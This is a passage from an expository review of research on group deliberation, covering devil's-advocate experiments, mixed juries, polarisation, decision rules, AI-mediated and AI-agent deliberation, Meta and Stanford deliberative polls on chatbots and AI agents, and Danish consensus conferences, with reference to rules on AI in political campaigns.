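Instead of inviting people who disagree, a company can ask an employee to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. In one of her experiments, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered a compensation case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other participants but that the experimenters had prepared in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. Another person, B, either agreed too or argued for a high award. When B argued for a high award, some participants believed that B meant it and others knew that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate, but B's arguments were identical.

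Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with further support for the view they already held. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. They tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one who agreed with the assigned position, one who disagreed with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. A sincere dissenter did better than all three. Dissent seems to be less effective when it is presented as an assignment, even if the person arguing it believes it.

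In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, whereas nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. A devil's advocate cannot be persuaded and has no reason to concede.

These experiments measured what individuals thought after encountering an objection, and a group that has to discuss one may respond differently. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise this doubt about such studies generally. They also cite reviews in which devil's advocates and similar techniques improved group decisions, though the extra structure may have caused the improvement. Assigned dissent is probably better than none. An OpenAI employee arguing Eric Wilson's case against the campaign ban might improve the draft somewhat, but Wilson would probably improve it more by arguing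 the case himself.

### Mixed juries

People who expect to deliberate with people unlike themselves may prepare better, even before anyone disagrees with them. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) showed 200 people in Michigan, most of them on jury duty, a half-hour video of a Black man's trial for sexual assault. He divided them into 29 mock juries, each with six members after he excused the spare jurors. Fourteen juries were all White, and fifteen had four White and two Black members.

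Mixed juries discussed an average of 30.5 of the 46 main facts, against 25.9 for all-White juries. They talked for twelve minutes longer but made fewer factual errors, 4.1 against 7.3. Most of the difference came from the White jurors. Those in mixed juries each raised 5.3 new facts, against 4.3 in all-White juries, and made fewer mistakes. Even before the discussion, 34% of White jurors in mixed juries favoured conviction, against 51% in all-White juries.

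Sommers suspected that White jurors serving with Black jurors worried more about appearing prejudiced and so examined the evidence more carefully, but he did not measure this. The mixed juries were also more willing to discuss racism. Someone mentioned it in five all-White juries, and each time another juror objected that it was irrelevant. In mixed juries, someone objected in two of the nine cases where it was mentioned.

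The experiment can't show that mixed juries reach better verdicts, because only one of the 29 juries convicted and nobody could judge whether the verdicts were correct. Sommers also didn't choose the Black jurors for their opinions. But his results suggest that counting a new member's arguments will understate that member's effect. If a voter deceived by a chatbot sat with an AI company's policy staff, the staff might check their own claims more carefully, even if the voter said very little.

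### When talk makes people more extreme

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a test of the prediction that discussion moves like-minded people further in the direction they already lean. In the experiment, 63 Colorado citizens met in groups in Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or Colorado Springs, a conservative one, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects, and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also came to agree more with one another, and the two cities ended up further apart.

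Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, got a different result when they gave like-minded groups moderators and rules. They surveyed a random sample of adults around Turku, Finland, about immigration and scored their answers from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned the rest to like-minded or mixed groups. The 207 people who attended the one-day event heard a factual briefing and received written rules about respecting others and giving reasons. They spent about four hours, including lunch, in groups of about eight with a trained moderator, who stepped in if somebody dominated, withdrew or became abusive.

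Opponents of immigration who met only one another became 0.67 points more permissive. Opponents in mixed groups moved much further, from 4.33 to 6.12. Supporters in mixed groups did not move, and supporters who met only one another became slightly more permissive, which was the only sign of polarisation. People learned about as much in like-minded groups as in mixed ones.

Some of the 0.67 may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers picked people for their strong answers, and people picked that way tend to give milder answers the next time. But the supporters, who were picked the same way, did not give milder answers. A bigger problem is that every Finnish group had a moderator and rules, so the comparison with Colorado cannot separate the effect of facilitation from the effects of country, subject and time.

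Later experiments varied the discussion rules. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* tested whether deliberative norms reduce polarisation among people who agree. *Samtal om svenskan*, by Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, studied like-minded discussions about Swedish, a minority language in Finland, and concluded that discussion rules with moderation counteract polarisation. This makes facilitation a more likely explanation for the difference from Colorado. It also fits *Deliberative Distortions*, which found no routine polarisation in 21 deliberative polls. Those polls also use moderators.

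A company that can only assemble people who agree can still benefit from rules and a moderator. It would benefit more from including opponents, judging by the 1.8 points that Finns who favored restrictive immigration policies moved in mixed groups. That shift may not have been an improvement, however. These participants may have heard better arguments, or they may have disliked appearing hostile to immigrants in front of strangers, and it is impossible to tell which from their questionnaires.

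### Facts and moral questions

Discussion in small groups can also make a large crowd's estimates more accurate. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), asked 5,180 people at a live event questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, agreed on an answer in groups of five, and then answered alone again. The average of the groups' answers was much more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. Even the average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones.

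Condorcet's theorem suggests that discussion is risky because people who listen to each other may come to share mistakes. Navajas and colleagues avoided much of this risk by keeping the groups separate. Members of each five-person group could correct one another's wild guesses, but they could not spread an error to other groups. This supports splitting a large assembly into several tables and comparing their conclusions, at least when the assembly is estimating a quantity, such as the number of voters who receive AI-written messages.

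Moral questions have no true value for this averaging to approach. In *Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* (2019), Navajas and another team asked crowds in two countries how acceptable they found controversial actions. People then discussed their differences in groups of three and tried to agree on a score. Groups reached consensus more often when the members with extreme views were unsure of them and a member with a moderate view was confident. These confident moderates had the most influence on the group's score and seem to have acted as mediators.

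The outcome measured here is agreement, and a group can agree on a compromise that is worse than either extreme. For example, if a full campaign ban stops deception but an unenforceable partial ban only burdens honest campaigns, a confident moderate may lead the group to the worst option.

### Unanimity and who gets to speak

Experiments on decision rules provide some evidence against the theory that a veto makes people less frank. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington compared twelve-person mock juries that had to be unanimous with ones that needed only ten or eight votes. Unanimity led to longer and more thorough discussions, and jurors in small factions took a larger part in them. Under the eight-vote rule, once eight jurors agreed, they had less reason to keep listening to the other four.

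Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv tested the theory of strategic voting more directly in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). Each member of a group received a private clue about which of two jars the experimenters had chosen, and the group then voted. Sometimes the experimenters paid members in ways that gave them conflicting interests. When members could not communicate, the outcome depended heavily on the decision rule, much as theorists had predicted. When they could exchange messages first, most revealed their clues truthfully, and majority rule and unanimity produced more similar results. People were more honest than the theory implies, though the stakes were only a few dollars.

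The decision rule can also affect who speaks. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker had groups of five decide how to redistribute income among themselves, varying the number of women and whether the decision required a majority or unanimity. In most mixed groups, women spoke less than their share and had less influence. The gap disappeared when a few women deliberated under unanimity, which meant the others needed their consent, or when many women deliberated under majority rule, which gave them power. In groups with many women, unanimity strengthened the few men instead.

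No single rule therefore protects quieter members in every group. A convenor who seats one campaign consultant among nine safety researchers might choose unanimity to protect the consultant, but the same rule would also protect one safety researcher among nine consultants. The findings about gender may not apply to differences of opinion, since an outnumbered lobbyist may still be the most practised speaker in the room.

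Asking for unanimity can leave a group without a decision when its members do not share a goal. The groups hiring a pilot all wanted to find the same candidate, and every one reached a decision within 55 minutes. Sommers also asked his juries for unanimity, but about four in ten had no verdict when he stopped them after an hour.

### AI as mediator

Researchers have recently tried using a language model as a mediator. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and puts forward the one with the strongest predicted support. The members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

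Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Members' views also moved closer together during the process. Text analysis showed that successful statements included some of the dissenters' criticisms while still reflecting the majority view. The researchers replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample.

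A mediator that people like may still leave somebody out. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, favour AI-assisted deliberation but warn, citing studies published between 2023 and 2025, that language models often give minority views too little space in summaries, partly because such views are scarce in training data. Even a proportional summary can give a minority view too little space. Suppose 100 people comment on a rule that requires campaigns to label AI-written messages, and eight point out that screen readers used by blind voters skip the label. A proportional ten-sentence summary would give their objection less than one sentence, though it may be the only comment that identifies a defect.

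Endorsement is weak evidence that a statement would make a good rule. "Campaigns should not use AI to deceive voters" would win wide support in almost any group, but it would not settle whether a campaign may send a thousand honest, individually tailored appeals. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a study where AI agents, each representing a simulated person, drafted rules for large groups of cooperating AI agents. General statements satisfied the simulated people so easily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. To produce real disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that one priority could gain only if another lost.

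*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of turning a set of opinions into one statement. Language models judged how well each statement represented the participants and how easily a policymaker could draft from it. No method did best on both measures. Statements rated closest to everyone's position tended to be less usable, which looks a lot like dilution. The comparison covered only ten discussions and used no human judges, so it can't show how large the trade-off would be for real policymakers.

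### AI as stand-in

Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues built, lets people take part in discussions through an AI agent without being there themselves. The agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views and joins discussions on their behalf. It writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. A voting method that compares the statements two at a time then picks the winner. Users can correct their agent later, and a weekly email shows them something it has done.

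Agents acting alone gave fairly similar opinions. Opinions within the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical texts, compared with 0.649 when the agents had first interviewed their users about the topic. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer notes on the user did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who took part in them may have been unusual, but the pattern suggests that the models gave their own standard answers where they lacked information. A process that relies on such agents could lose the dissent it is meant to gather.

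Anthis and colleagues found a further risk in how users instruct their agents. In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, they randomly varied the instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences, in percentage points, between the person's preferred budget and the final one. For example, if someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four priorities, and the group settles on 25 percent for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the score is 80.

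People gained influence by telling their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact numbers. Telling it to argue more analytically made no detectable difference. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did those that ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. A lobby that tests its instructions and pays for the best model could therefore gain an advantage without a better case, which would be a cheap form of capture. A convenor could reduce this advantage by setting a fixed message length and giving everyone the same model.

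The researchers then had 746 people try three procedures: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget. Most preferred to take part themselves. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. People changed their views more when they took part directly.

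These ratings don't measure which procedure produced the best budget. The other four members were always AI agents playing invented people, so no one in the study argued with a human opponent. People might well be less satisfied with a discussion in which a real campaign consultant or a real victim of a deepfake refused to give way.

### What organised interests would do differently

Most participants in these experiments were strangers who met once, had no employer to answer to and would never have to live under the decision. By contrast, a trade association's representative at talks on an AI code of practice may be persuaded by an argument and still have to oppose it.

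In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera gave groups a task in which members had to combine their information to discover that their first preferences were wrong. Some groups had reason to cooperate and others to compete. Competing members withheld more of the facts that only they knew, were more reluctant to abandon their first preference, and made worse decisions. The reluctance explained more of the decline in decision quality than the withholding did, so forcing companies to hand over their test results would probably solve only part of the problem.

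Experiments with strangers may also understate what longer negotiations can achieve. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify a suspect from a set of clues. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues. When each member held clues that the others lacked, groups with at least some members who knew each other did better, because they pooled what they knew. Negotiators who meet for a year have time to learn to pool information, but also to build up resentment.

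Laboratory tasks are too short to test Mancur Olson's claim that well-funded interests outlast everyone else, and few experiments let participants profit from delay. Groups asked to choose a pilot gained nothing by failing to decide, but a company that prefers the existing rule can gain from each month that a new one is delayed.

Volunteers can stay away, however. In Finland, Grönlund and colleagues invited 183 opponents of immigration to a discussion day, but 97 did not come, despite the offer of a 90-euro gift certificate. Those who stayed away held stronger views than those who came, so the researchers measured opinion change only among the milder opponents.

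## Deliberative polls with control groups

People also stay away from deliberative polls, but they involve far more people than a laboratory experiment and deal with real policies. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised the method in the 1980s. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the aim is to learn what a representative sample of the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it in depth. Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several polls on AI since 2023, some of them with technology companies.

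### How a poll works

In October 2023 the lab and Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe how it worked:

1. The polling company YouGov surveyed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 of them were interested in taking part.
2. The organisers divided these volunteers at random. They invited 3,974 to the event and kept 1,502 as a control group, who would answer the surveys but not deliberate.
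3. The invited group received a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee had vetted.
4. Participants met by video in small groups of about ten. Software moderated the discussions, giving people turns of up to 45 seconds, prompting those who had not spoken and intervening if anyone was uncivil.
5. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a plenary session.
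6. Participants and controls answered the survey again. In the end, 1,545 people had taken part and 1,108 controls had completed both surveys.

Participants in a deliberative poll do not have to agree on a joint text, so the poll cannot end in stalemate and nobody has to soften a proposal to win consent. But participants can only rate the proposals they are given, so whoever writes the proposals has considerable power over the result.

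### What the control group can and cannot rule out

Opinions can change between two surveys for reasons other than deliberation. A chatbot scandal may be in the news, or people may think more about a question because a pollster has asked it. These things should affect the control group too, so researchers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change.

The 2023 poll asked whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without informing them. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), American participants' average fell by 0.97, to 4.15. The control group's average fell by 0.37, so the event lowered support by an estimated 0.60 points or about that. In Germany, support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users fell by 0.69 among participants and 0.50 among controls. The difference of 0.19 could easily be chance, so the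 participants' fall isn't clear evidence that deliberation had an effect.

The comparison is less reliable when the two groups differ at the start. Only 39% of the people invited took part, whereas 74% of the controls answered the second survey. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more open to changing their minds, and weighting the sample by age, sex and education doesn't correct for that. German participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event. The largest effect in Germany, 1.01 points, was on whether chatbots should get their information mainly from organisations in the user's own country. About half of that effect came from a fall in the control group's score, which had started 0.70 points above the participants' score.

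A single control group cannot show which part of the event changed people's minds. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used two control groups for *California Considers*, a poll on the future of the state, and showed the video briefing to only one of them. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of the video without any discussion.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), by Cynthia Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, that isolated the effect of discussion. Residents discussed an airport expansion, already a prominent local dispute, and a little-known proposal for towns to share tax revenue. Half discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first, and they were surveyed between the two discussions. By then everyone had been given the same briefing, but each half had discussed only one subject. Discussion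 had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing than on opinions about the airport.

Many questions about AI are probably more like revenue sharing. Before the 2023 event, about one in five Germans had no opinion on whether an entertainment chatbot should be unpredictable. A deliberative poll may therefore change opinions on AI quite easily, but they might change just as easily again when people hear a new argument.

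### Partisans in one room

The best-known test of the method with strongly opposed participants is America in One Room. In 2019, 523 registered voters from 47 states spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy. A control group of 844 answered the same questions. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports large shifts that brought the parties' policy views closer together, and much less hostility towards the other party.

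The researchers had found extreme disagreement between Democrats and Republicans on 26 of 49 proposals. By the end of the weekend the parties had moved closer on 22 of the 26, and 19 of these changes were statistically significant, according to Stanford News (2021). Some shifts were very large. For example, the share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%.

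"Closer" here means a smaller gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican. The gap can shrink even if only one party changes its views, and even if the two parties remain on opposite sides of the question. Fishkin's team held an online version about climate and energy in 2021, with 962 participants and 661 controls, and opinion changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. Majorities of Republicans came to support serious action to cut greenhouse gases, and Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants. But most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas, which is the sort of specific commitment a rule has to contain.

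The moderation of 2019 does not seem to have lasted. PolicyEd (2022), an educational site of the Hoover Institution, says the experiment moderated participants' attitudes in the short run and increased their civic engagement in the long run, and asks readers why participants eventually returned to their old views. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found an indirect effect on how people intended to vote in the presidential election a year later, which they attribute to greater civic engagement. The reversion matters more to someone writing rules, because a consultant who accepts a limit on AI campaigning at the end of a deliberation may oppose it the following year.

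### How much disagreement helps

In *How Much Disagreement Is Good for Democratic Deliberation?* (2015), Kevin Esterling, Archon Fung and Taeku Lee compared tables with different mixes of opinion at CaliforniaSpeaks, a day of public meetings about health care reform in 2007. The event was not a deliberative poll. Discussions went better at tables with moderate disagreement than at tables where people largely agreed or were sharply divided.

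Organisers of deliberative polls assign people to small groups at random, so the mix of views in each group depends on chance. If one person in ten holds a view, about 35% of groups of ten will include nobody who holds it (0.9 to the power of 10), and another 39% will include exactly one. A random sample of a few hundred people is also unlikely to contain many campaign consultants or chatbot developers. Organised dissenters mostly have to make their case through the briefing and the expert panel rather than as group members.

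Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, tested whether people in these groups really reconsider or just drift towards the average. Suppose four people score a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8 before a discussion. If their scores afterwards are 3, 4, 5 and 6, everyone is still in the same order. If they are 4, 3, 6 and 5, the group has the same four scores, but two pairs of people have swapped places. A statistic called Kendall's tau measures the difference. With no ties, it is

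τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

There are six pairs, so tau is 1 in the first case and (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33, in the second.

Goyal and colleagues applied this measure to the 2023 poll and to Meta's 2022 poll on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds, which had more than 6,000 participants in 32 countries. Participants changed places more than controls did on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. This suggests that drift alone doesn't explain the changes, though people who answered the second survey carelessly would also change places.

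Control groups consistently converged just from answering the survey twice, whereas participants converged on some issues and moved further apart on others. A convenor who surveys only the participants could therefore mistake the effect of repeating the survey for agreement reached through discussion. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers whose findings were also mixed, with roughly half finding that deliberation increases polarisation and half that it reduces it.

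### What people decided about chatbots

The 2023 poll produced the most detailed figures on AI. The table shows the percentage in favour of six proposals before and after the event. A dagger marks a country where participants' average score changed significantly more than the control group's, or in a different direction.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 42 → 30† | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38† | 44 → 34† |
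| Use them if the user is informed and can delete them | 77 → 83† | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88† | 67 → 78† |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62† | 47 → 52 |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78† | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Let informed users use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37† | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
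| Let all chatbots say things some find offensive if users are informed | 56 → 50† | 41 → 42 | 48 → 51 | 45 → 51 |

Opinion converged most clearly on consent. Large majorities in all four countries accepted the use of past conversations if people knew about it and could delete them, and support for using them secretly fell everywhere. People stayed divided over offensive answers and romance. German support for romance rose by 11 points, while opposition stayed at about 50% and "don't know" answers fell from 13% to 5%. Discussion therefore seems to have helped undecided people form a view more than it won over opponents.

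Participants' changes in opinion differed significantly from the controls' in 30 of 144 comparisons (36 proposals in each of four countries), while chance alone would produce about seven. The event therefore had some effect, but it left most opinions roughly where they would have been without it. Eleven of the significant differences were in Spain and only four were in the United States.

Views diverged between some groups within the same country. The gap between Brazilian men and women on whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from 7 to 14 points. In Germany, people aged 18 to 24 became more favourable to offensive and humanlike chatbots, while older people became less favourable. Gaps generally narrowed between people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't.

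Participants were also asked how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, and no answer won a majority in any country. After the event, 19% of Americans wanted a reminder with every reply, 37% wanted periodic reminders, 39% wanted a single notice at registration and 3% thought no notice was necessary. Chang and colleagues report the single notice as the most popular option. But if the people who wanted constant reminders would settle for periodic ones, periodic reminders would beat the single notice by about 56% to 42%. A rule-writer would then have to choose between the most popular first choice and the option that would win a vote between the two.

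The report names no Meta rule that changed as a result. Meta's internal rules on romance were far from what participants had asked for. In August 2025, Reuters reported that a Meta document allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, so those questions had a more visible effect on its rules than the preferences of the 1,545 participants.

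### Later polls on AI

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025 on proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulated algorithms that make or inform decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home. The lab recruited 202 participants and 273 controls from across the United States, and 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, the rights of consumers, and how to divide legal responsibility between the companies that develop these systems and the companies that use them.

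These provisions are a better test than general statements about chatbots because they assign specific duties. But 52 people are too few to measure opinion in Colorado precisely. Even with perfect random sampling, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The sample also gives ordinary residents a say without giving employers, landlords or software companies a reason to accept the outcome. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the law with a lighter one focused on disclosure. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the change but doesn't connect it to the poll.

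A month after the Colorado poll, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance, and some also served on the expert panels.

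Participants favoured agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if there were privacy safeguards or the user had to approve an action before the agent completed it. In both countries, people preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture, as long as the agent asks about it instead of guessing from location or language.

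The two countries differed more in a separate Meta poll of 300 Americans and 250 Indians on AI wearables, such as smart glasses. Both groups strongly supported letting users control when a device records. But the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* reports that Americans favoured individual choice about using the devices in public, while Indians slightly preferred government rules. Averaging the two countries' results would have hidden this difference, and a company that sells one product in both still has to decide which preference to follow.

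Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) says that the agents poll helps companies understand what people expect, but it doesn't identify any rule or product that changed. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities of security, privacy and safeguards. A company can agree in this way without changing anything. Stronger evidence that the poll influenced companies would be a company dropping a feature it wanted to launch, or adding an approval step that made its agent slower. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has announced a 2026 forum with more companies and a broader scope.

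### Whether a changed opinion is a better one

Critics object that a change of opinion doesn't prove that anyone's judgement has improved. Participants may have followed a slanted briefing, given in to the most confident person in the group, or told the organisers what they seemed to want to hear. In the 2023 poll, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries (in Spain, from 66% to 75%). That result suits a company that makes chatbots, and the comparison with the control group does not cover the question about AI's impact.

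Fishkin replies that the poll is meant to show what the public would think under good conditions, and that researchers must keep testing whether the conditions are good. On this view, an opinion that stays the same is as valuable as one that changes, because the person has kept it after hearing the opposing arguments. He also draws on the psychologist Ziva Kunda's work on motivated reasoning. People often look for reasons to believe what suits them, but try harder to be accurate when they think their views will matter and they have to explain them to others.

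The lab supports this reply with results from knowledge tests. In the 2023 poll, the share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose from 40% to 60% in Germany, from 34% to 50% in the United States, from 29% to 46% in Spain and from 25% to 33% in Brazil. Gains on the other four questions were mostly smaller, and Brazilians did slightly worse on the question about how chatbots work. Only 37% of Americans could pick the correct answer to that question after the event.

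These gains are only modest evidence of better judgement. The briefing contained all the answers, so the test mostly shows that people read or listened to it. The lab's table of results also doesn't include the control group. Chang and colleagues found that correct answers tended to replace "don't know", which suggests that people learned new facts more than they corrected false beliefs. Knowing what a hallucination is may not help someone decide whether adults should be free to have a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

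Evidence about what changes people's minds supports Fishkin's case more. Goyal and colleagues also studied a 2021 poll of 617 participants at American colleges, using a language model to rate 6,232 statements from the discussions. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and the same was true, slightly less strongly, of members who hadn't spoken about it. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views with examples or anecdotes, but not when they introduced new information. This pattern fits reasoned persuasion better than simple conformity. However, a vivid anecdote can also mislead, and the poll had no control group.

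Most of this evidence comes from people who run deliberative polls. A writer for Democracy Journal who attended one described the method as "more or less owned and operated" by Fishkin. Fishkin holds the trademark, and any fees for using it support his lab. An outside team could test the method by writing two equally accurate briefings that emphasise different arguments and assigning them to groups at random. If the groups formed different opinions about the same AI rule, the briefing would explain more of the result than Fishkin allows in his reply.

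## Danish consensus conferences and their effect on law

The lay people in a consensus conference set the questions, help choose the witnesses and write the report, unlike participants in a deliberative poll. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised Denmark's parliament, held the first lay conference of this kind in 1987. The board's admirers credit its conferences with several laws.

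### From medical experts to lay people

Consensus conferences began in American medicine. *The issue of framing and consensus conferences* (2001) traces them to 1976, when rapidly rising health care costs alarmed the US Congress. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, responded by holding conferences at which a panel of experts assessed a medical technology and published a joint statement. Denmark's Medical Research Council then adopted the idea for medical subjects.

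The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up in the mid-1980s, kept the hearing and the joint statement but put lay people on the panel and made the experts witnesses. According to Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, the Board wanted policymakers to understand the social side of new technologies and the public to have an informed debate. By 2002 it had held 22 conferences, on subjects including food irradiation, infertility, road pricing and electronic surveillance, and organisers in more than a dozen other countries had copied the format.

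### Two weekends and a hearing

According to its *Consensus Conference*, the Danish Board of Technology recruited a panel by writing to about 1,000 randomly chosen adults. From those who wanted to take part, it picked 14 who differed in age, sex, education, occupation and region. Meanwhile, a planning committee of specialists approved an introductory text, often written by a science journalist, and listed possible witnesses.

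The panel spent two weekends studying the subject. Its members wrote the questions for the conference and chose witnesses from the committee's list, which could include interest groups as well as scientists and officials. A facilitator with no expertise in the subject helped them work together.

The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the public. In the three-day version, 12 to 15 witnesses answered the panel's questions on the first day. The next morning the panel cross-examined them, and the audience could ask questions too. The panel then drafted its report alone, usually late into the evening. On the last day it presented the report to the witnesses, the audience and the press. Witnesses could correct factual errors but could not change the panel's opinions. Hendriks adds that some conferences gave witnesses a right of reply, after which the panel could revise its text.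 The Board sent the final report to members of parliament with the witnesses' written contributions.

Organised opponents therefore testified but did not help write the final document. They had no veto and could not trade their support for an exemption. This makes stalemate, or recommendations weakened by bargaining, less likely than in a negotiation. But it also leaves opponents free to fight the result, because they have promised nothing.

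### When a panel member disagrees

The report shows where the witnesses disagreed, but often not where the panel members did. The Danish Board of Technology says that the panel "strives to find unanimous formulations", and its description does not provide for a minority report. newDemocracy, an Australian research foundation, expects members to disagree, but its guide *Consensus Conferences* limits the report to what they can all accept. Health Canada, the Canadian health ministry, however, says in its guide to public involvement that the verdict need not be completely unanimous.

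Perko (2025), in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, distinguishes this kind of consensus from both a majority vote and a negotiated deal, because members are supposed to reach a shared understanding through discussion. There may therefore be no vote count to show that a recommendation passed by eight to six. Suppose 13 members want strict limits on AI campaign messages and one wants a total ban. The fourteenth can persuade the others, ask for stronger wording or drop the point. If she drops it, the report will read the same as if she had agreed all along.

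In laboratory experiments, groups tend to settle on a view before hearing everything their members know, and a consensus conference panel writing late at night also has a deadline. The panel could easily add a sentence to its report recording how many members objected and why, so that lawmakers could see how firm the agreement was.

The record of Denmark's Council of Ethics gives organisers little reason to fear that publishing dissent would weaken a report. The Council, an expert committee founded in 1987, was also meant to produce consensus. *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) reports that the Council's members found agreement very difficult and that many of their recommendations set out where they differed. Politicians usually disregarded the advice even when the members did agree.

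### Opposed experts before a lay panel

A May 2003 conference on environmental economics shows how lay people can handle witnesses who contradict one another. Environmental economics puts a price on environmental damage so that governments can compare costs and benefits. Denmark's government had recently founded an institute for this kind of analysis under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician and well-known critic of environmentalists. Some scientists and left-of-centre politicians saw the institute as a pretext for cutting spending.

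For *Experts on public trial*, Blok (2007) observed the conference, studied its documents and interviewed the organiser. Nine of the 19 witnesses had trained as economists. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, a conservation campaigner and an environmental sociologist. The economists' supporters assured the panel that the profession agreed on its basic principles and methods.

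The sociologist then suggested a discount rate of zero. Economists use a discount rate to give future costs and benefits less weight. At 4% a year, damage of 100 kroner in 50 years' time counts as about 14 kroner today (100 / 1.04⁵⁰), whereas at zero it counts as the full 100. Her suggestion started a debate in which the economists revealed how far they disagreed about the rate, and the panel listed this disagreement among its concerns. A dissenting witness had got the other side to disclose something useful, which is what a group needs, judging by Bauer and Haret's model.

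The panel accepted environmental economics as a useful practical tool, provided that analysts always stated the uncertainties, researchers from other disciplines helped design and check the studies, and politicians kept responsibility for ethical choices. These are sensible rules for any technical method that influences policy, and most of the panel members had been new to the subject a few months earlier.

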